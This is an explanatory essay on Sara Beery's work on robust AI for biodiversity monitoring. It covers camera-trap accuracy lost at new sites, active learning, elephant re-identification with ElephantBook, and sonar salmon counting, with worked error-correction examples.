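# Sara Beery on Robust and Responsible AI for Biodiversity Monitoring

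## What Beery argues and why

Sara Beery is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who builds AI systems that find, identify and count wild animals. She works in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. In papers, talks and interviews since about 2018, she has argued that ecologists need automation to keep up with their data. She also argues that automated systems fail when conditions change, so experts have to check the output before anyone acts on it.

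Beery began working on the subject as an undergraduate at Seattle University, in a project to recognize individual snow leopards in photographs. She earned her doctorate at Caltech, where she defended her thesis, *Where the Wild Things Are* (2023), in May 2022. During an internship at Microsoft, she and Dan Morris built MegaDetector, a model that finds animals in pictures from automatic cameras. By the time of the thesis, more than thirty organizations used it to sift their images. She also worked at Google on Auto Arborist, a project to monitor urban forests, according to *Sara Beery*, a biography on the Aspen Global Change Institute's site. She now runs a lab at MIT and directs CV4Ecology, a three-week course in which ecologists learn to build computer vision models.

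### The backlog

A camera trap is a fixed camera in the wild that automatically takes a picture when something moves in front of it. An ecologist who collects these pictures from a forest trail for several years can tell whether leopards there are becoming scarcer. In slides for a 2020 seminar, *Improving Computer Vision for Camera Traps*, Beery cited estimates by Eric Fegraus of Conservation International that there are millions of camera traps worldwide and hundreds of millions of images.

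Someone then has to look at the images, most of which may show no animals. Beery's thesis cites an estimate from the Snapshot Serengeti project in Tanzania that 90 percent of its pictures were empty. In a 2021 interview with the news site Mongabay, *Boosting human and machine expertise with conservation tech*, she said her own network of 100 cameras in Kenya took 18 million pictures in two years. At one second per picture, looking through a single year's worth would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a full-time job even without the time needed to tell similar antelope species apart.

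Other collection methods also produce data faster than experts can analyze it. One survey flight can bring back 200 terabytes of video, and in a few days entomologists can trap thousands of beetles, which will take an expert months or years to identify. In *Participatory AI highlights paths to sustainability* (Bender, 2024), Beery says that the vast majority of the data sits untouched on hard drives under someone's desk.

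Beery returns to the example of the Idaho Department of Fish and Game in the slides, the thesis and the Mongabay interview. When her group began working with the agency, it was five years behind on its camera trap pictures, with about five million unprocessed. A team of ecologists worked on the sorting full-time, Beery wrote, but each year's new pictures kept them from catching up.

Such a delay hurts policy. Suppose wildlife managers change a rule on hunting or grazing and set up cameras to see how the animals respond. If the pictures reach an analyst five years later, the rule will have been in force all that time, good or bad, and the managers will probably have made other changes that make its effect harder to isolate. Beery told Bender that "you can't wait five years to find out that your management strategy was bad". In the Mongabay interview she does not name an Idaho policy that went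 wrong unnoticed, so the harm is an inference from the documented backlog, though a persuasive one.

Some decisions have a much shorter deadline. On the American public radio programme TED Radio Hour, in the episode *Decoding nature’s hidden patterns* (2025), Beery described campaigns that ask cities to switch off their lights while migrating birds pass over, because the lights draw birds into the cities, where they die flying into windows. She said most birds cross the United States on a few days of the year, so a city needs to switch off its lights only briefly. But it has to know which days beforehand, so a count that arrives the following spring is too late.

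Beery wants faster monitoring because wildlife is declining. The thesis opens with the 2020 *Living Planet Report* from the conservation organization WWF, which gave an average fall of 68 percent between 1970 and 2016 for mammals, birds, amphibians, reptiles and fish. Beery later restated this to Bender as a loss of almost 70 percent of all wild animals on earth. That misstates the index, which averages the changes in the populations it tracks, so a steep fall in a small population can count as much as one in a large population. The case for faster monitoring still holds, because a manager needs to know about a particular herd or river whatever the global average is.

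Automation saves labour. Beery told Mongabay that partners reported spending 50 to 80 percent less time labelling camera trap data, and in the essay *AI & Ecology* (2026) she described a change from years to days. Washington State Magazine's *Quick, Spot the Animals* (2026) similarly reports that AI has cut wildlife tracking time from months to days. These figures measure speed and don't show whether quicker answers lead to better policy. Beery replied "I think we'll see" when Mongabay's reporter asked her in 2021 what her work had contributed to policy changes.

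### Why a good test score can mislead

A developer trains a model on labelled examples, then tests it on others held back from training. The training and test pictures come from a distribution P, and the pictures a user later feeds in from the field come from a distribution Q. A low error rate on P predicts a low error rate on Q only to the extent that Q resembles P, with the same animals, backgrounds and lighting turning up in about the same proportions.

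Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model trained on pictures of antelopes in dry yellow grass faces a shift when rain turns the grass green. Generalization is how well a model works on places, times or species it was not trained on. A bobcat classifier generalizes well if it still recognizes bobcats at a camera in the next valley. Beery explained to Mongabay that if bobcats often pass one camera, a model can instead learn the shortcut of labeling any picture with that camera's background "bobcat". Such a model scores well on other pictures from the same camera. Beery's own early models lost much of their accuracy on pictures from cameras not included in their training data.

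Camera traps make this kind of error more likely because they don't move. A fixed camera takes thousands of pictures of the same rocks and trees, and an impala that grazes in front of it for ten minutes may fill dozens of frames. Standard methods treat each frame as independent evidence, though the whole burst provides little more information than a single frame. Beery adds in her thesis that the animals are often blurred, too close or too distant, and that some of the labelling needs expertise.

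Biodiversity data also has a long tail, meaning that a few species fill most of the data and most species appear rarely. On an African savanna, cameras may record zebras every day and an aardwolf, a small relative of the hyena, once a season, even though the aardwolf may be the reason for the study. This imbalance leaves the model with few examples of rare species and makes its overall accuracy misleading. If 950 of 1,000 pictures show zebras and 50 show rarer animals, a model that answers "zebra" every time is 95 percent accurate. But its recall for the aardwolf, the share of real aardwolf pictures that it labels correctly, is zero.

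The data also shift over time, even when the cameras stay in place. Beery told Bender that, because of climate change and human encroachment in the East African parks where she has cameras, "models that are trained this year don't work next year". She gave no figure for how badly they fail, and taken literally the remark is surely too strong, since zebras look the same from one year to the next. The weaker claim, that accuracy declines by an amount nobody knows in advance, is enough to support her conclusions.

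### Checking that does not stop

If conditions keep changing, a test result is valid only for a limited time. Beery told Mongabay that any AI model that informs conservation policy needs to be continually verified and validated to rigorous standards. In a 2023 talk, *Lessons learned in deploying CV for ecology*, she described good performance on a benchmark (a standard set of test data) as a first step and a small part of what a trustworthy system needs. Such a system also needs people and computers to run it, software maintenance and continual quality control.

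Beery prefers systems with a human in the loop, where people label, check or correct a model's output as part of normal use. In Kenya, for instance, a program proposes which elephant a photograph shows and a person confirms the match.

The work needed to check a model depends heavily on the species. Suppose an ecologist labels 400 pictures chosen at random from this season's collection and finds that the model got 90 percent of them right. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 0.015, so the model's accuracy on the whole collection is probably within about three percentage points of 90. Even with millions of pictures, that precision takes perhaps a day of labelling, or somewhat more if many of the 400 come from the same few bursts. But a species that appears in one picture in a thousand will turn up less than once on average in a random 400, so the ecologist will learn almost nothing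 about how often the model misses it. Endangered animals are usually rare, so the check is weakest for many of the species that policy is meant to protect. A serious programme has to search for pictures of them deliberately, which takes more work.

Larger models may ease the problem, because a model trained on data from more of the world should encounter fewer unfamiliar cases. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then used for many tasks, so the same one might identify both a hummingbird and the flower it is feeding on. AIhub's *Interview with AAAI Fellow Tanya Berger-Wolf* (2026) reports that Berger-Wolf, a computer scientist, is developing one for biology. Beery has worked with IBM and Google DeepMind on whether their large geospatial models can help to monitor biodiversity from space. But she points out in the thesis that the United States and Europe have far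 more species records than the Amazon, sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia, where diversity is greater. Even a model trained on all the available data would therefore have fewer examples from these more diverse regions.

### Overclaiming and distrust

Around the time Beery found that her first models failed at new cameras, papers were claiming that machine learning had solved species identification in camera trap pictures. Her main objection to such claims, as she explained to Mongabay in 2021, is the harm they do to conservation groups. Someone publishes a paper or blog post promising something that nobody has tested properly, such as that everyone should buy 20 drones to monitor their animals. A conservation group with little money believes it, spends what it has and puts in months of effort. The drones don't do the job, and the group goes back to its old methods. When another technologist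 offers a tool, perhaps one that does work, the group won't take the risk again.

Overstating what one product can do also harms other people's tools, because it erodes the trust they will need. In *Technical Difficulties*, an interview with Beery for the conservation technology network WILDLABS, Warren (2021) discussed how hype also affects the way conservationists see failure. A tool that misses one animal in ten may still be useful, but it will disappoint someone who expected it to be flawless.

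Beery did not tell Mongabay how many groups had given up on technology in this way, and she named none. Her argument rests on what she had seen while building these tools and on a plausible mechanism. One objection is that if monitoring is as urgent as she says, caution also does harm, because pictures go unread while a usable tool is being tested. Her answer is that researchers should take on the risk, since failure is a normal part of research and they are best able to bear it. She wants them to do the first rounds of trial and error in partnership with local organizations, and to make sure a system works before others risk their budgets on it.

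Some of those failures have nothing to do with accuracy. Beery planned to send the pictures from her Kenyan cameras to cloud-based models through a local company with the best internet connection in the country. Speed tests showed that uploading a single hard drive would take six months, so her team mailed the drives to Caltech. A benchmark would not have revealed this problem. It is one reason she insists on fieldwork and on building only what someone has asked for, a rule she states in MIT's *AI for Conservation and Community Building*.

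CV4Ecology addresses the problem by training the ecologists who use these systems. The first course ran at Caltech in August 2022 and the fourth at the Smithsonian Conservation Biology Institute in Virginia in January 2026. Applicants must already have a research question and the data they plan to use, according to CV4Ecology's *Call for Applications*. *Teaching Computer Vision for Ecology* (Cole, Stathatos and colleagues, 2023) describes how the teachers, including Beery, train ecologists to evaluate computer vision systems as well as prototype them. An ecologist who can measure a model's recall on her own pictures does not have to rely on a vendor's claims, and can repeat the measurement next year. However, three weeks of full-time training is difficult for a small conservation group to manage, and the course takes mainly graduate students and junior researchers.

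By 2025 Beery was making the same case about AI in science generally. She told TED Radio Hour that computer scientists tend to assume their tools will solve other people's hard problems, and that researchers must evaluate AI in ways that test their claims about it.

### Values and scope

Even if a model passed every check, people would still have to decide what to do with its results. In her 2026 essay, Beery imagines an ecology in 2035 in which AI systems help to test hypotheses and design experiments, while scientists supply the ethical judgment. A fisheries manager can learn from an accurate count how many salmon came up a river to spawn. But deciding how many to leave for the river, the bears and next year's fishing boats requires a choice between interests that cannot be settled with a better camera.

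Beery's public arguments are about tools for ecology. Her warnings about unreliable models concern miscounted animals and wasted budgets, and do not amount to a position on the risks of AI in general. The most general question she took up on TED Radio Hour was about AI's energy use. She replied that the large generative models behind chatbots probably use the most energy, while much of the AI her field builds is small by design because it has to run in a rainforest or on a savanna without access to a data centre.

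## Camera traps: accuracy lost at new sites

Beery began to distrust test scores early in her doctorate at Caltech, when she was building species classifiers for researchers at the US Geological Survey and the National Park Service in Southern California. Her first models looked nearly perfect, but the researchers wanted a model that would work on any new camera they set up. When she trained on images from some cameras and tested on images from others, accuracy fell from about 95 percent to 60 percent, she told Mongabay.

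### The twenty-camera test

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018) randomly picked 20 cameras from a collection in the American Southwest. Together these had taken 57,868 pictures. The researchers called ten of the camera sites "cis" locations, using pictures taken there on even days for training and those from odd days for testing. The other ten were "trans" locations not used in training, with nine reserved for the final test and one for tuning.

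All 20 cameras stood in one region with the same animals, and the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets. The main difference at a trans camera was the view. The researchers reviewed earlier camera trap studies, including one with 94.9 percent accuracy on Snapshot Serengeti. None of these studies had reported results on cameras left out of training.

| Task | Measure | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
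|---|---|---|---|
| Name the species from the whole image | Error (lower is better) | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Name the species from the cropped animal | Error (lower is better) | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Locate the animal in a single image | Mean average precision (higher is better) | 77.1% | 70.2% |
| Locate the animal, using the most confident image of each burst | Mean average precision (higher is better) | 84.8% | 84.1% |

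Mean average precision is a score that rewards a detector for finding the animals without raising false alarms.

The whole-image results are equivalent to 81 percent accuracy at familiar cameras and 59 percent at new ones. Beery remembered 95 and 60 percent, so her figure for new cameras is about right, but her figure for familiar ones is much too high. She may have been thinking of earlier, unpublished models or of a more lenient test. The published drop of 22 points is a better figure to cite than the 35 she remembered. It is still bad, since the error rate more than doubled.

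Beery and colleagues also estimated that a model would need 10,000 training examples of a species to match, at new cameras, the error rate it reached at familiar cameras with 500. They based this estimate on straight lines fitted through widely scattered points, so the factor of 20 is rough.

Other groups have found similar losses. Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, tested models on pictures from Parks Canada. Their best model's accuracy fell from 95.6 percent at the training locations to 68.7 percent at unseen ones, according to Fergus's summary in *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026). This drop is close to the one Beery describes when speaking.

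### Why a random split hides the problem

The simplest way to test a model, shuffling all the pictures and holding some back, overstates its accuracy on camera-trap data because a camera takes several frames about a second apart. The first frame of a coyote can end up in the training set and the second in the test set, so the model is tested on a picture nearly identical to one it trained on. Splitting by day, as in the 2018 experiment, prevents this, but the same rocks and trees still appear in both sets.

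Suppose camera A takes 90 pictures of bobcats and 10 of coyotes, while camera B takes 10 of bobcats and 90 of coyotes. A model that ignores the animals and only recognizes the two backgrounds will be right 90 percent of the time. At a third camera, where the two species are equally common, the same model will be right only about half the time. Training encourages this shortcut because the label "bobcat" doesn't indicate which pixels show the bobcat.

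Results from cropped images support this explanation, since cropping removes most of the background. It reduced the error at new cameras from 41 to 20 percent and halved the gap between new and familiar cameras to 11 points. However, the error at new cameras was still more than twice the error at familiar ones. A crop keeps a little of the ground around the animal, and lighting and camera angle also differ between sites, so the background is probably only part of the problem.

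### Finding the animal before naming it

Models that had to locate an animal, without naming its species, lost only about seven points at new cameras when given a single image, and almost nothing when they could use the best image of a burst. MegaDetector builds on this result by drawing a box around any animal and leaving the species unidentified. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed that each organization then train a small classifier on animals cropped from its own cameras' images.

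The team ran the detector on 4.8 million pictures from the Idaho backlog. Sixteen machines finished in under three days, and the project's owner at the agency estimated that staff no longer needed to look at about 80 percent of the images. Average precision ranged from 0.885 to 0.988 across six regions of the state, even though the detector's training data had no camera trap pictures with snow. The detector mistook some branches and rocks for animals, so the team deleted detections that stayed in exactly the same place for many frames. This rule could presumably also delete animals that stay still, such as a sleeping deer. The species classifier for Idaho was still in training when they published, so these results only cover detecting animals, which is easier than identifying their species.

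Conservation organizations ran over 100 million images through MegaDetector in a single year, according to Beery (2022), in *Open Challenges in Generalizable Computer Vision for Ecology*. Such wide use is good evidence that the tool is helpful, but it doesn't show how many animals the tool misses. Norouzzadeh, Morris and colleagues (2019), in *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting*, tested an early version on Snapshot Serengeti. It correctly judged whether a picture was empty 91.7 percent of the time, but it marked as empty about 134,000 of the roughly 848,000 pictures with animals, or 16 percent. The team counted only detections with at least 90 percent confidence. A lower threshold would miss fewer animals but leave people more empty pictures to look through.

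### Labelling thousands of animals instead of millions

Someone still has to label species in images from each new project. Active learning reduces that work by selecting which images to label. Norouzzadeh's group, which included Beery, built an active learning system that uses the detector.

First the detector crops out the animals. A second network then turns each crop into a list of 256 numbers, which can be treated as a position on a map. The researchers trained this network on a different camera trap collection, using sets of three pictures: an animal A, another animal P of the same species, and an animal N of a different species. The penalty for each set is

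L = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m, 0),

where d is the distance between two pictures on the map and m is a fixed margin. The penalty is zero only when N is farther from A than P is, by at least m. Training therefore pulls pictures of one species together and pushes other species away.

Next, a person labels 1,000 randomly chosen crops, and a small classifier learns from them. In each later round, the system picks another 100 crops, the person labels them, and the classifier trains again. The best selection method spread its picks across the map so that every unlabelled crop was fairly near a labelled one. After about 14,000 labels, the system matched the 90.9 percent accuracy of an earlier model trained on 3.2 million labelled images.

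The 99.5 percent saving reported by Norouzzadeh and colleagues is correct but flattering, because it compares their system with labelling every image. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) point out in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* that a huge collection full of near-duplicates needs few labels however one chooses them. In the seven studies they found that gave the saving relative to random choice, the average was 64 percent. Norouzzadeh and colleagues did beat random choice, but they ran each experiment once, on data that volunteers had already labelled. They expected the method to transfer better to new locations because it removes the background, but they did not test this.

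The system picks informative pictures, so the labelled set is not a fair sample of what the cameras recorded. McEwen and colleagues warn that an ecologist can't reuse those labels to check the model's accuracy. If the system favours the pictures it is least sure of, for example, the model will look less accurate than it is. The ecologist needs to label a separate random sample for checking, and has to fit both sets of labelling into the same available time. Few published estimates of the labelling effort saved include this extra work.

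### Making the harder test standard

Better methods were of limited use while developers kept testing them on cameras from the training data. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark Beery helped create, brought together real datasets in which the test data differ from the training data. One is a version of iWildCam, a camera trap dataset from a competition series Beery helped run. Its test images come from cameras that are not in the training data. Developers can now show whether a new method works at new sites and compare their results directly.

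Alsini (2026), in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, reviewed 201 journal articles on AI for camera traps and found that only 62 percent included a test of a system beyond its training data. That share has not risen since 2020. When researchers did run such tests, performance fell by six to nearly seventy points. The review left out papers from conferences, where many computer vision researchers publish, so the share for the whole field may differ.

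### Does broader training data solve it?

These models may have failed because they trained on too few places. The 2018 models trained on pictures from ten cameras, while models today can train on pictures from all over the world. With thousands of backgrounds in the training data, any one background would be a poor predictor of the species, so the shortcut would stop working.

MegaDetector supports the objection, since one detector trained on varied data works across many habitats. So does Auto Arborist, an urban forest project with 2.6 million tree records from 23 cities. Beery reported in her 2022 talk that models trained on all the cities did better than models trained on a single city or region. This shows that training on trees from other cities helps, but it doesn't show how well a model would do in a new city, because the training data already included examples from all 23.

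Gardiner, Mougeot and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test on moths in *Bridging Domain Gaps for Fine-Grained Moth Classification Through Expert-Informed Adaptation*. They used BioCLIP 2, a biological foundation model that relates images to text and was trained on 214 million images. They trained a simple classifier on its output with curated photographs of 101 Danish species, then tested it on pictures from automatic moth cameras. It scored 97.6 percent on curated photographs and 88.3 percent on the camera pictures, while a small general-purpose network dropped from 88.1 to 59.4 percent. Broad training cut the loss from 29 points to 9. However, the dataset had the same number of pictures for every species, so it left out the long tail of rare species.

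The most thorough test on camera traps is less encouraging. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied 546 cameras, each with at least six months of pictures. They first ran BioCLIP 2 without training it on the site, but gave it a list of the species known to occur there. Accuracy averaged 84.3 percent, with each species counted equally. It was above 90 percent at 161 cameras, which is good enough for many purposes, but only between 50 and 80 percent at another 162.

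Updating the model with labelled pictures from the new site, the natural remedy, can make it less accurate. The researchers did this in time order at 20 cameras, training on everything up to one period, usually a month, and testing on the next. Accuracy fell at all 20, from an average of 75.8 percent to 53.2, and at one camera from 66 percent to 11. The two most common species make up about 71 percent of a typical camera's pictures, so the updated model predicts them too often and makes mistakes when the seasons change and other animals appear.

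A more careful update worked better. Jeon and colleagues changed only a small set of added weights, to preserve what the model already knew, and adjusted the training penalty for how common each species was. The adjusted penalty for a picture of species y is

−log( n_y exp(s_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(s_c) ),

where s_c is the model's score for species c and n_c is the number of training pictures of that species. Since the counts already favour common species during training, the model has less reason to raise their scores. In use, the counts drop out and rare species get a fairer chance. This brought the average at the 20 cameras to 82.2 percent, although accuracy still fell at five of them.

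Even the initial 84.3 percent depends on favourable conditions. The main test left out species with fewer than 10 pictures in a period and relied on the list of local species. In a smaller check on ten cameras, the researchers replaced the local list with all 1,096 categories in their data, and BioCLIP 2's accuracy dropped from 82.5 to 37.8 percent. An ecologist can supply a good list for a well-studied park, but not for a forest being surveyed to find out what lives there.

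*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) reports similar results. Stevens compared 46 vision models on nine ecological tasks, and accuracy on ImageNet, the usual benchmark of web photographs, explained only 34 percent of the variation in their scores. On iWildCam, BioCLIP 2 scored 24.7 out of 100 on a measure that gives rare and common species equal weight, while DINOv2, a general model with no biological training, scored 30.5. Stevens trained only a simple classifier on top of each model, so these scores understate what full training could achieve. A system built for the task has reached 66.7.

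The long tail also limits how broad a dataset can be, because many species have few photographs. Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 10,000 photographs of vertebrate species found in Colombia. For species with some of the fewest public photographs, estimated accuracy was 6 to 12 percent in most groups and 41 percent for mammals. The model couldn't decline to answer, and newer models may do better. But adding more photographs of common animals won't help much with species that few people have photographed.

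A recent British test suggests that broad and local data work best together. Fergus took DeepFaune, an open French model, and trained it further on 28 British categories. On pictures from a separate citizen science project, the adapted model was 88.8 percent accurate, against 56.5 percent for the latest DeepFaune and 59.0 percent for SpeciesNet, a global model trained on more than 65 million images. Most of the gap between DeepFaune and the adapted model came from DeepFaune's coarser labels. It labels every squirrel "squirrel", but Britain protects red squirrels and treats grey ones as invasive, so monitoring there needs to distinguish them. When Fergus scored DeepFaune and the adapted model on the coarser labels, DeepFaune was slightly ahead, at 91.4 percent. Local training with about 150 pictures per category gave nearly the same accuracy as training with the full set of 42,719.

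The objection is partly right, because broader training greatly reduces the average loss of accuracy and lets a small team adapt a model with modest data. But an ecologist still can't tell from the average whether the model will work at a particular new camera. Jeon and colleagues tried to predict a model's accuracy at each camera from its confidence and found only a moderate correlation, with many cameras far from the trend. For now, the reliable way to find out is to label a random sample of pictures from the new camera and count the mistakes.

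## Elephants and salmon: where people check the machine

An ecologist who labels a random sample of a model's answers learns how often the model is wrong, but not which of the other answers need correcting. In Kenya's Maasai Mara, Beery helped build a system in which a person confirms every match between an elephant and its record. She also works on software that counts salmon in sonar video, where so many fish swim past that staff can't check each one without losing most of the time the software saves.

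### Naming every elephant

Elephants that raid crops tend to do it again, so rangers at the Mara Elephant Project, a Kenyan conservation group, want to know which animals are responsible. This requires re-identification, or recognizing the same animal in different pictures. GPS collars also track individuals, but they cost $15,000 to $20,000 per elephant, Beery told Mongabay. Some projects rely on a few experts who know a population by sight, but that leaves little data for anyone else to check.

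*ElephantBook* (Kulits, Wall and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that Beery and the Mara Elephant Project built instead. Rangers photograph a group of elephants from several angles. Later, someone draws a box around each elephant and labels all pictures of the same animal with one number. That person then writes a code for each animal's visible features, using a scheme from the South African group Elephants Alive. The code covers sex, age, tusks, the tears and holes in each ear, and anything unusual, such as a missing tail.

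Next, one model finds the ears in the photographs, and an algorithm called CurvRank traces their edges and compares the curves with those of known elephants. ElephantBook ranks the known elephants by the score

S = D − 0.1 × C,

where D is the average difference between the two feature codes and C is the strength of the ear match. A low score means a likely match. Each feature adds 0 to the difference if the codes agree, 1 if they disagree and 0.6 if either coder left it open. Age has a weight of only 0.4, because people find it hard to judge. A ranger then looks through the ranked candidates and decides which of them, if any, is the elephant in the new photographs.

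When the database held two earlier sightings of each elephant, the right animal was among the top five candidates for 66.7 percent of sightings and among the top 15 for 92.9 percent. Seven undergraduates with no special knowledge of elephants wrote the codes, which is good evidence that non-experts can use the system. But only 33 elephants had enough labels for this test. If the database held no others, a random list of 15 would include the right one 45 percent of the time. The Mara has thousands of elephants, so finding the right one there is much harder.

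The handwritten codes generally produced better matches than the ear contours did, and combining the two worked best. People therefore supply much of the information behind the system's ranking, as well as approving the result.

A model working alone would struggle because both the elephants' appearance and the population change. If an elephant tears its ear, the contour no longer matches the one on record. An elephant may also be missing from the database because it is newly born or passing through, and an ordinary classifier can only choose among the animals it was trained on. The population looks too small if a ranger accepts a false match, because two elephants then share one record, and too large if the ranger misses a true match and one elephant gets two records.

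People cope better with these changes, Beery told Mongabay, because they can learn from a few examples. They also use what they know about the elephants' social lives. Someone who recognizes a tuskless female can guess which relatives are likely to be with her. In 2021, Beery was working with other researchers to give the software similar information.

None of the rangers on the monitoring team began as elephant experts. The coding scheme draws their attention to the features that distinguish one elephant from another, and they practise on every sighting. Their work also gives the model new training data. Initial training took one week, according to Kulits and colleagues, although estimating age still required considerable expertise. Beery's account of how the rangers learn is plausible, but she bases it on observing the team, not on testing their skill.

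In 2021 Beery told Mongabay that there were an estimated 8,000 elephants in the Mara, and in 2024 she told Bender that the system could monitor a population of close to 2,000. Kulits and colleagues cite a census of 2,493 in the Greater Mara and put the connected population, which extends into Tanzania's Serengeti, at more than 7,000. The 8,000 probably refers to that larger population, while the 2,000 describes the elephants that the project monitors, so the difference isn't evidence of a decline. By 2024 the system was also using the veins in the ears and features of the face.

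### Counting salmon by sonar

Salmon managers need to know the escapement, the number of fish that get upriver to spawn, so that they can limit fishing when too few are getting through. They don't need to recognize individual fish. Sonar cameras use sound to make a grainy grey video of the fish, even in murky water. Traditionally, experts watch the video and count the fish.

Kay, Kulits and colleagues (2022), in *The Caltech Fish Counting Dataset*, automated the experts' procedure in three steps:

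1. **Detection:** A model draws a box around each fish in each frame.
2. **Tracking:** A program links the boxes into paths by predicting where each fish will go next, since the fish look too similar to match by appearance.
3. **Counting:** The program draws a line down the middle of the picture and counts each fish whose path begins on one side and ends on the other.

Subtracting the fish that went downstream from those that went upstream gives the net passage.

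The team, which included Beery, trained the system at one site on the Kenai River in Alaska. They calculated its error rate by adding the errors in the upstream and downstream counts and dividing by the true number of crossings. They considered a rate of up to 10 percent as good as a human expert's, and the system's rate was below 5 percent at the training site. But it rose to 32.3 percent on the Elwha River in Washington and 53 percent at Kenai Channel, which is close to the training site.

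To find the cause, they replaced the detector's boxes with the correct ones and ran the tracker on those. The counts became much more accurate at every site, so most of the error came from detection. Each river has its own bed, sediment and sonar settings, and the detector mistook unfamiliar patterns for fish. On the Elwha, these false detections often made the count too low, because the tracker joined a real fish's path to a false box and lost the fish before it crossed the line.

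Subtracting the average background from each frame and adding information about motion cut the error at Kenai Channel by 40 points, but the same step apparently erased a small fish that was still.

Some of the error at Kenai Channel may have come from the human labels. When Van Horn, Stathatos and colleagues (2026) had the site's videos relabelled in *CFC26*, the new labels contained 55.1 percent more fish paths. The original labels had therefore missed about a third of the fish, so some of the software's apparent false detections could have been real fish.

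### Adapting to a river without labels

A new sonar camera soon produces a lot of video, but labelling it takes time. Domain adaptation adjusts a model to a new place or time, often using unlabelled data from the new setting. In *Align and Distill*, Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024) used it to adapt a fish detector from the Kenai to Kenai Channel.

Their method uses two copies of a detector that has already trained on labelled pictures from the old river. One copy, the "teacher", marks the fish in a lightly altered picture from the new river. The other, the "student", receives a heavily altered version of the same picture and learns to give the same answer. The student also keeps training on the labelled pictures from the old river. After each step, the teacher's internal weights change according to

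teacher = α × teacher + (1 − α) × student,

where α is between 0 and 1. When α is close to 1, the teacher changes slowly, so one bad batch of pictures does little damage. The teacher also passes on its degree of confidence, which avoids turning a doubtful fish into a definite yes or no.

At Kenai Channel, the new method's average precision was 0.6 points higher than the next-best method's, according to the paper's results section, though the introduction gives the lead as 2.0 points. The method came within 0.9 points of a detector trained on labels from the new site. These scores measure detection, so they don't show how much the fish counts improved. They also rely on the test labels that Van Horn and colleagues later found incomplete.

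The project's larger contribution may be its fairer comparisons. Earlier researchers had given their adapted models better general training than the unadapted models used for comparison. Kay and colleagues gave both the same training, and much of the apparent benefit of adaptation disappeared. In a test of moving from video-game street scenes to real ones, the unadapted model beat every previously published method.

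Even the new method depended on some labels from the new site, which the researchers used to choose settings and decide which version of the model to keep. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work did the same, and that all these results are therefore an upper bound. A manager with no labels could easily choose a worse version.

### Choosing a model with a few labels

Careful selection can reduce the number of labels needed to choose a model. CODA, a method from Beery's lab, picks the best of several ready-made classifiers by estimating each one's pattern of errors. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, represent that pattern as a confusion matrix, a table with entries

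M(c, c′) = P(the model answers c′, given that the truth is c).

One entry might be the probability that a model calls a tiger a leopard.

CODA first pools all the models' answers into provisional labels and uses them to make a first estimate of each table. It then uses the tables to calculate the probability that each model is the most accurate. Next, it selects the picture whose true label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, and a person labels it. If the leading models all agree on a picture, its label will probably do little to separate them. After each label, CODA updates the tables and selects another picture.

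Justin Kay, a doctoral student in the lab, explains in MIT EECS's *3 Questions* that if a model has done well on, for example, 50 labelled pictures of tigers, it will probably do well on the remaining tigers too. When it classifies another picture as a tiger, any model that classifies it differently is more likely to be wrong. CODA can therefore use each label to assess several models.

The researchers tested CODA on 26 tasks. It found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80 percent of the time. It beat all the other selection methods on 18 tasks, including the iWildCam camera trap dataset.

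CODA did badly on two text tasks where one category was much more common than the other. On one, it ended up selecting a model that gave the same answer every time. It did well on iWildCam despite a similar imbalance, but it selects for overall accuracy, which can hide failures on rare species. Even the best available model may be poor. As with active learning, measuring its accuracy takes a separate random sample. CODA works only with classifiers so far, so a salmon biologist could not yet use it to choose a complete fish-counting system.

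### Correcting the count on the Klamath

Managers on the Klamath River in Northern California need to know how accurate their salmon counts are, because a change in a model's accuracy from one year to the next can look like a recovery or a collapse in the population. Beery said on TED Radio Hour in 2025 that the removal of four dams had opened 800 square miles of salmon habitat, and that close to 10,000 salmon may have entered it in the first year. She did not say how much of that estimate came from automated counts. The conservation group California Trout has sonar cameras in the river, and Beery's team visited the staff there who use and evaluate the models.

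Suppose 10,000 salmon come upriver in each of two years and the model makes no false detections. In the first year it finds 90 percent of the fish and counts 9,000. In the second year conditions change, and it finds 70 percent and counts 7,000. A stable run now looks 22 percent smaller, and a manager might restrict fishing unnecessarily.

Staff can correct this by watching a random sample of the second year's video. If they find 500 fish, of which the model had found 350, or 70 percent, the corrected count is 7,000 / 0.7 = 10,000. With a sample of 500, the 70 percent is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so the true run is probably between 9,500 and 10,600. The range would be wider if the sampled fish came in a few large groups. Staff have to repeat the check every year, because correcting the second count with the first year's 90 percent would give only about 7,800.

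If the model also makes false detections, the correction becomes

N = K × p / r,

where K is the model's count, p is the share of counted fish that are real and r is the share of real fish that it finds.

The correction also depends on how many fish the staff notice. Suppose the sampled video contains 500 fish, but the staff notice only 400, including all 350 that the model found. The model then appears to find 87.5 percent, and the corrected count is 8,000. The missing labels at Kenai Channel show that this is a real risk. For their new labels, Van Horn and colleagues gave people the video and an echogram, a single image that shows the sonar data over time. A faint moving fish appears in the echogram as a clear line.

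Real models can have errors as large as those in the example. Van Horn and colleagues, who include Beery, found that models that did well on the 2022 dataset did not do well in deployment. So they built a larger test from eleven sites on nine rivers, with training video from earlier dates than the test video. They trained one model on all the sites, and others with the test site left out. The table gives the error in net passage at five of the sites, with a minus sign where the count was too low.

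| Site | Site left out of training | Site included in training |
|---|---|---|
| Nushagak, Alaska | +2.8% | −2.8% |
| Klamath, California | −17.5% | −4.4% |
| Elwha, Washington | −26.9% | −11.5% |
| Mad, California | −82.8% | −44.8% |
| Eel, California | −100% | −66.7% |

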